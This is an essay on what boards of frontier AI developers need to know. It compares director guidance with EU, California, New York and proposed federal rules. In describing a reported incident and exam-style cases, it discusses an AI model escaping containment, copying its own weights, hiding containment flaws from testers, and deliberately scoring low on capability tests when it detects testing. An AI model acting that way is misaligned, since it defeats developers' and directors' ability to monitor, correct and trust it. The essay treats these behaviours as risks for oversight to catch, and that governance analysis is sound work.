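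Frontier AI has reached boardrooms as a cybersecurity concern. In the second half of June 2026, NACD asked 132 public company directors which business issues would top their boards' agendas in the next quarter. Sikora (2026) reports in *NACD Quarterly Survey* that boards' attention to AI had reached new levels, centred on cybersecurity. The increase followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Claude Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws in software.

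In May, Australia's signals intelligence agency and its two main financial regulators each responded to advances in AI by issuing guidance on the cyber risks. According to AICD and the Human Technology Institute, the guidance included rapid patching and tighter control over privileged accounts.

This is sensible advice for companies that might be attacked, such as the bank, whose directors need to ask how quickly their staff can repair a flaw. The developer's directors need to ask whether to release a model that can find such flaws, who should get it first, and how long defenders will need to prepare. The survey that Sikora describes recorded concerns like the bank's, and the guidance addresses those fairly well, but none of the six documents helps directors with the developer's questions.

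### OpenAI's pause

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a real incident that helps show what a developer's board would have to ask. A research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026.

OpenAI says its frontier training now runs with no live internet access and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

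If a director had heard about the incident on 20 September, she would have needed to ask the ten questions in the table before agreeing that training should resume. The table also shows which of them the frameworks would have supplied.

| Question | Supplied? | Nearest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model reach on the internet, and what did it do there? | Partly | AICD and the Human Technology Institute want logs of what agents do |
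| Did it get round a restriction, or did a person or a faulty setting let it through? | Partly | AICD and the Human Technology Institute list reasons why agents exceed their instructions, but evading a control isn't one |
| When did staff notice, and how soon did the board hear? | Yes | AICD and the Human Technology Institute treat late escalation as a red flag; the IoD asks about incident reporting |
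| Could it have copied its weights or left a program running elsewhere? | No | None |
| What is the worst this model could do with more access? | Partly | The IoD asks about tripwires for "nefarious capability" |
| Which other models run under the same arrangements? | Partly | The IoD asks for a real-time inventory of AI systems in use, which might leave out models still in training |
| Who may halt training, and how quickly does it stop? | Partly | The IoD wants a tested way to pause a system after deployment |
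| What evidence would be enough to resume? | No | None |
| Has anyone outside the team that wants to resume checked the repair? | Yes | The IoD and AICD both recommend independent assurance |
| What does each week of delay cost, and is that affecting the decision? | Yes | Kenny and Denzel ask how the company will balance revenue growth with its values |

The frameworks supply three of the ten questions, and a competent director would probably have thought of those three anyway. She could also ask them after a factory fire or a theft of customer data. The two questions that the frameworks don't supply at all are specific to companies that train powerful models, and she would need some knowledge of AI to judge the answers.

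The question about halting shows why a veto is not enough. A board would struggle to meet in 35 hours, let alone 35 seconds, so directors have to settle beforehand who may give the order and ensure that nobody will punish that person for a false alarm. They should also ask whether 35 seconds is fast enough. A job running 1,000 copies of a model, each producing 100 tokens a second, could produce 3.5 million tokens before it stopped. Most of that output couldn't reach outside systems without an internet connection, but with one it could include a great many messages or commands.

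The IoD's questions about its review committee would help a little with the preparation. They cover whether staff have a formal way to raise concerns and how often the committee reports to the board. A developer could use the same arrangement to make sure that an engineer who notices something odd overnight knows whom to call.

The evidence needed to resume is harder. Suppose managers told the board that they had closed the gap and then run 100 trials in which the model failed to get out. That sounds convincing. But if the model still had a 3% chance of escaping in each trial, and the trials were independent, the chance of 100 clean results in a row would be:

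0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

That is nearly 5%, so 100 clean trials can't comfortably rule out an escape rate of 3%. Over a training run with thousands of opportunities to escape, even a rate a tenth as high would very probably lead to another escape. The director would want to know how many trials there had been, how closely they resembled real training, and whether the model might behave differently when tested.

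OpenAI now has its strongest models test the containment constantly, which produces far more trials than people could run. The company therefore relies partly on the models to find flaws in their own containment, so a director should ask how anyone would know if a model had found a flaw and not reported it.

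## What do the rules for frontier developers ask of a board, and should director guidance follow?

Lawmakers have covered much of what the directors' guides leave out. The European Union, California and New York now have rules or codes for companies that train the most capable models, and members of Congress have proposed more. These measures deal directly with weapons, loss of control and stolen model weights, but almost all of the duties fall on the company. The few provisions that mention directors give them a task or something to read, without requiring anyone to check that they understand it.

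### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm arising from the models' advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to do this, but developers can comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The underlying obligations are binding, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026.

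One of the code's commitments is about who in the company is responsible for what. The Commission presumes that a large developer has met the main part of it if the company assigns four jobs:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the board, such as the risk or audit committee, or to "suitable independent bodies".
- Managing the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
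- Monitoring goes to at least one executive who has no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance, which means checking that the whole process is adequate and reporting on it to the overseeing body, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit.

This structure is good because the board hears about danger from people other than the executive who wants to launch the model. The Commission also describes signs of a healthy risk culture that a director could check without technical knowledge, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

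However, it sets no standard of knowledge for the committee. The closest it comes is requiring the company to give people with these responsibilities "access to information and knowledge", along with staff, money and computing power. A committee could use that line to demand a briefing or its own adviser, but it wouldn't have to show that it had understood either. The European Commission is stricter about outside evaluators, because a developer that uses one must explain its choice by reference to qualification criteria.

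Because the code allows oversight by an independent body, a developer could also give that role to an outside council. The developer's board of directors might then have less to do with systemic risk than a reader of the code would expect.

### California and New York

In California, the law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

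- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Fifty people would fit on a coach, so this covers much more than threats to civilisation.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. Together, the definition and the list cover all five subjects on which the directors' guides are weakest.

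The ninth of the ten matters is "internal governance practices" to make sure the rest happens. Each developer decides what those practices are, and the clause does not require them to involve the board.

SB 53 mentions directors only in a provision on whistleblowers. Large developers must let employees who manage catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

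This may matter more to a developer's board than anything else in the law. If shareholders sued directors in a Delaware court for ignoring red flags, quarterly warnings from safety staff would make it hard for the directors to claim that nobody had told them.

But a red flag only helps if directors recognise it. Suppose they read in a report that a model seemed to realise it was being tested for dangerous capabilities and did badly on purpose. A director who knows something about AI would want to know how the testers had ruled this out before the company released the model, but one who doesn't might be pleased with the low score, since the company was hoping for one.

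The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same clause on internal governance as California's law, and its rules on transparency and reporting likewise put no duty on directors. But developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million each, compared with $1 million. The $3 million maximum is only 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

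Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original required developers to name senior people responsible for compliance, while the amended version requires them to describe their internal governance instead. A well-written description is more informative than a name, but a board can question a named person.

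New York could still go further than California. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could conceivably use that power to specify what good internal governance includes.

### The proposals in Congress

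Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they would divide the work of checking models differently:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally.
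- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, with independent organisations verifying its safety.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors' summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes duties for companies and powers for the government, including safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, but doesn't mention directors. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said that they were still seeking expert advice on the text, so a directors' association could still ask for a clause on boards.

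External safety audits are coming sooner than any of these bills. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire auditors. Directors will then have an expert opinion that doesn't come from management. That should help a great deal, but they will have to decide what to do when the auditors and the head of research disagree.

### Does the EU's AI literacy duty reach directors?

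Article 4 of the AI Act also sets a rule about knowledge. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems, so it covers the bank with the customer-service agent as well as the frontier developer.

The EU weakened this rule in 2026. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the result as a compromise between the EU's member governments, which wanted to make literacy voluntary, and the European Parliament, which wanted a more prescriptive duty. The change took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

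Directors may be covered, but this isn't clear. A non-executive director usually isn't an employee, but she might count as someone acting on the company's behalf if she uses its AI tool to summarise her board papers. The argument is weaker if she only votes on whether to release a model, even though her knowledge matters most then.

The duty falls on the company, not the individual director. A frontier developer could probably comply by inviting its directors to the introductory webinar it holds for new recruits.

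| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it gives the board to do | Knowledge required of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the obligations behind it are binding | Oversee systemic risk through a committee, unless an independent body does so | None; those responsible must have access to knowledge |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Receive whistleblowers' reports and the company's responses every quarter | None |
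| RAISE Act (New York) | Law; amended version starts on 1 January 2027 | Nothing specific; the developer describes its own internal governance | None specified |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts (federal) | Proposals | Nothing specific in the published summaries | None in the published summaries |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Binding, in its revised form | Nothing specific | Possibly some training, with no required level |

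### Are there too few boards to write for?

Lawmakers haven't said what a frontier developer's directors should know, so the publishers of director guidance could try. One objection is that very few directors would need such guidance. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, also spoke of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

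That discussion was about regulation, not training for directors, but the number of developers matters to both. If 15 developers had ten directors each, that would be 150 people, equal to about 0.6% of NACD's membership. A chapter on biological weapons would waste nearly everyone else's time and might make them take the rest of the guide less seriously.

These companies are few, but the EU, California and New York all wrote special rules for them because they could do so much harm. Their number may also grow. The California Legislature warned that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

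An association could leave its main guide unchanged and write a separate supplement of about 20 pages. The bakery chain's directors would not need to read the supplement, but investors might want to, since they have to decide whether to re-elect a developer's directors and have little to judge them by.

### Do general duties and broad principles already cover it?

Another objection is that a frontier developer's directors already have to oversee its most important risks. This is true. SB 53 leaves their existing duties in place, and their lawyers have probably told them about the Blue Bell case.

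But a director can know that she must monitor a risk without knowing what to look for. Blue Bell's directors could have understood the answer if they had asked how often the company found listeria in its factories. When a developer's directors ask how often a model tries to bypass its controls, the answer depends on how hard the testers looked, what access they had and whether the model could detect that it was being tested. Directors won't learn to ask about those things from the general duty of oversight.

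Defenders of the current guidance could also argue that broad principles age better than technical detail. The World Economic Forum's toolkit supports this argument, since its exercises are still useful but its description of AI is badly out of date. The rules for frontier developers are also hard to keep current. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) complains that SB 53 has no good way to keep up with AI. A state agency must recommend updates to three of the law's definitions every year, but it can't make them itself.

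However, the group's remedy is to let agencies set formal standards, which could include minimum safety measures, rather than to make the rules vaguer. The experts behind the EU chapter similarly asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AICD and the Human Technology Institute revised their guide after two years, so regular updates are feasible for a directors' association.

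Broad principles also last partly because they contain little that could turn out to be wrong. "Directors should understand the company's main risks" has been good advice for a century and will be for another, but it doesn't help a director work out what a low score on a capability test might mean.

### Could these directors learn elsewhere?

The simplest argument for guidance written for directors of frontier developers is that existing guidance may not suit them. Half of NACD's certificate course is about managing data and transforming a business, which is of limited use to the board of a company that makes AI models.

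However, a frontier developer can give its directors better training than any association could sell. It employs some of the world's leading AI researchers and can afford any outside adviser. Free material is also available. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, shows what a hypothetical frontier developer's safety framework might look like. It is based mainly on the EU code and includes a part on assigning responsibility for risk. A director could read it in an afternoon and compare it with her own company's framework.

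That would be a good use of an afternoon, but METR wrote its example for companies, not for individual directors, and a director would need some technical background to get the most out of it. Lessons from the company's own researchers may be excellent, but the teacher may be someone whose project she might have to stop. On an independent course, she could ask basic questions without showing management how little she knows.

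### Whose losses count?

Glass Lewis usually opposes directors over AI only when shareholders have been harmed. One could argue that this is the wrong test for a company whose mistakes may mostly hurt people other than its shareholders.

California and New York took the opposite approach, excluding any fall in the value of shares when they calculate damage to property. If a developer lost $100 billion in market value because a rival launched a better model, neither law would count the loss as a catastrophe. Both would count the release of a nerve agent that killed 60 people if the developer's model had helped someone to release it, whatever happened to the share price.

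Investors could reply that a company that caused a disaster would usually be harmed too, through lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The SAFE AI Act would strengthen that link by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Large pension funds also own shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than their stake in one developer.

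These are fair points, but the link does not hold for the worst outcomes, because shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares and others pay for the rest of the damage. It may not hold for smaller disasters either. If a developer were worth $1.3 trillion, $1 billion of damage would equal less than 0.1% of its value, and its share price could easily move by more than that in a single morning for no particular reason.

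A supplement for directors could deal with this without asking them to neglect shareholders. It could tell them to ask management for estimates of how much an accident might cost the company and how much harm it might do to everyone else. If the harm to everyone else were much larger, directors would know that a decision that looked sensible for shareholders might be reckless for the public.

### Does guidance about returns encourage speed?

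Much of the guidance is about getting value from AI, so a director of a frontier developer who had absorbed it might see delaying a model as a sign of ignorance.

But the guides also encourage caution, and there is no good evidence that one has ever made a board move faster. A developer's directors already feel regular commercial pressure from rivals and investors, and a few paragraphs of NACD guidance would add very little to it.

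That pressure can affect even a company that presents itself as cautious. In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reads as if business interests had prevailed over safety concerns. Whether or not he is right about this bill, a director needs to be able to recognize when that is happening in her own company.

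For that reason, the bigger weakness of the guidance is probably that it gives directors many reasons to approve a project but few technical grounds for refusing one. The EU code is a better model here because it calls for developers to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and to let staff challenge decisions.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that Anthropic had listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. The listing exposes its board to much of the regulation and outside scrutiny that public companies face. Anthropic will have to send shareholders proxy statements and disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert, and proxy advisers will recommend how to vote.

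No matching rule will require it to disclose whether any director can judge a test for dangerous capabilities. Shareholders of a listed company can ask, but Meta's thin disclosure in 2025 showed that they may not get an answer.

The timing is also poor for investors who want to apply pressure. Anthropic's first annual meeting as a listed company will probably be in 2027, when Glass Lewis is due to retire its standard policy. By then the SEC may have abolished the rule that lets shareholders put proposals on the ballot. How much shareholders' votes matter will depend on who can appoint the company's directors.

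In New York, going public will reduce what a developer must tell the state about its owners. Under the RAISE Act, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must list only those who own at least 50%.

A listing could also make directors more or less cautious. Public shareholders can sue over poor oversight, which might encourage a board to document its questions about safety. But shareholders also watch quarterly results, which might make it harder for the board to delay a profitable model by three months.

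### What a course for these directors could cover

A directors' association could reasonably base an exam on the rules for frontier developers, though the rules themselves don't set one. The association could work out what a board member needs to understand to oversee each requirement.

| What the company must do | What a director should be able to judge |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds for dangerous capabilities (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Whether a low score means that a model is safe, or that the test missed something |
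| Protect unreleased weights (SB 53, RAISE Act) | Who could copy them, and what a thief could do with them |
| Manage risks from internal use (SB 53, RAISE Act) | How many people and AI agents can use a model before testing ends |
| Describe the use of outside assessors (SB 53, RAISE Act) | How much time and access they had, and who chose them |
| Justify accepting a model's systemic risks (EU code) | Which evidence would change the conclusion |

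Such a course would need teachers who know the subject and don't work for a developer whose directors are attending. METR and the new safety auditors might supply some, though auditors who taught their clients' boards would also have a conflict of interest. With perhaps 150 potential students, it would be hard to cover the costs from fees, so an association might have to subsidise the course or share it with others.

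The exam could use cases instead of definitions. In one case, a model copies its own weights to an outside server, nobody is hurt, and the director has to say whom the company must tell and by when. If the developer has signed the EU code, it must report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. In California and New York, the incident counts as critical only if the model used deception to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would then have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. To answer, the director would have to find out whether the model had deceived anyone, and know enough about AI to judge whether the engineers' explanation was convincing.
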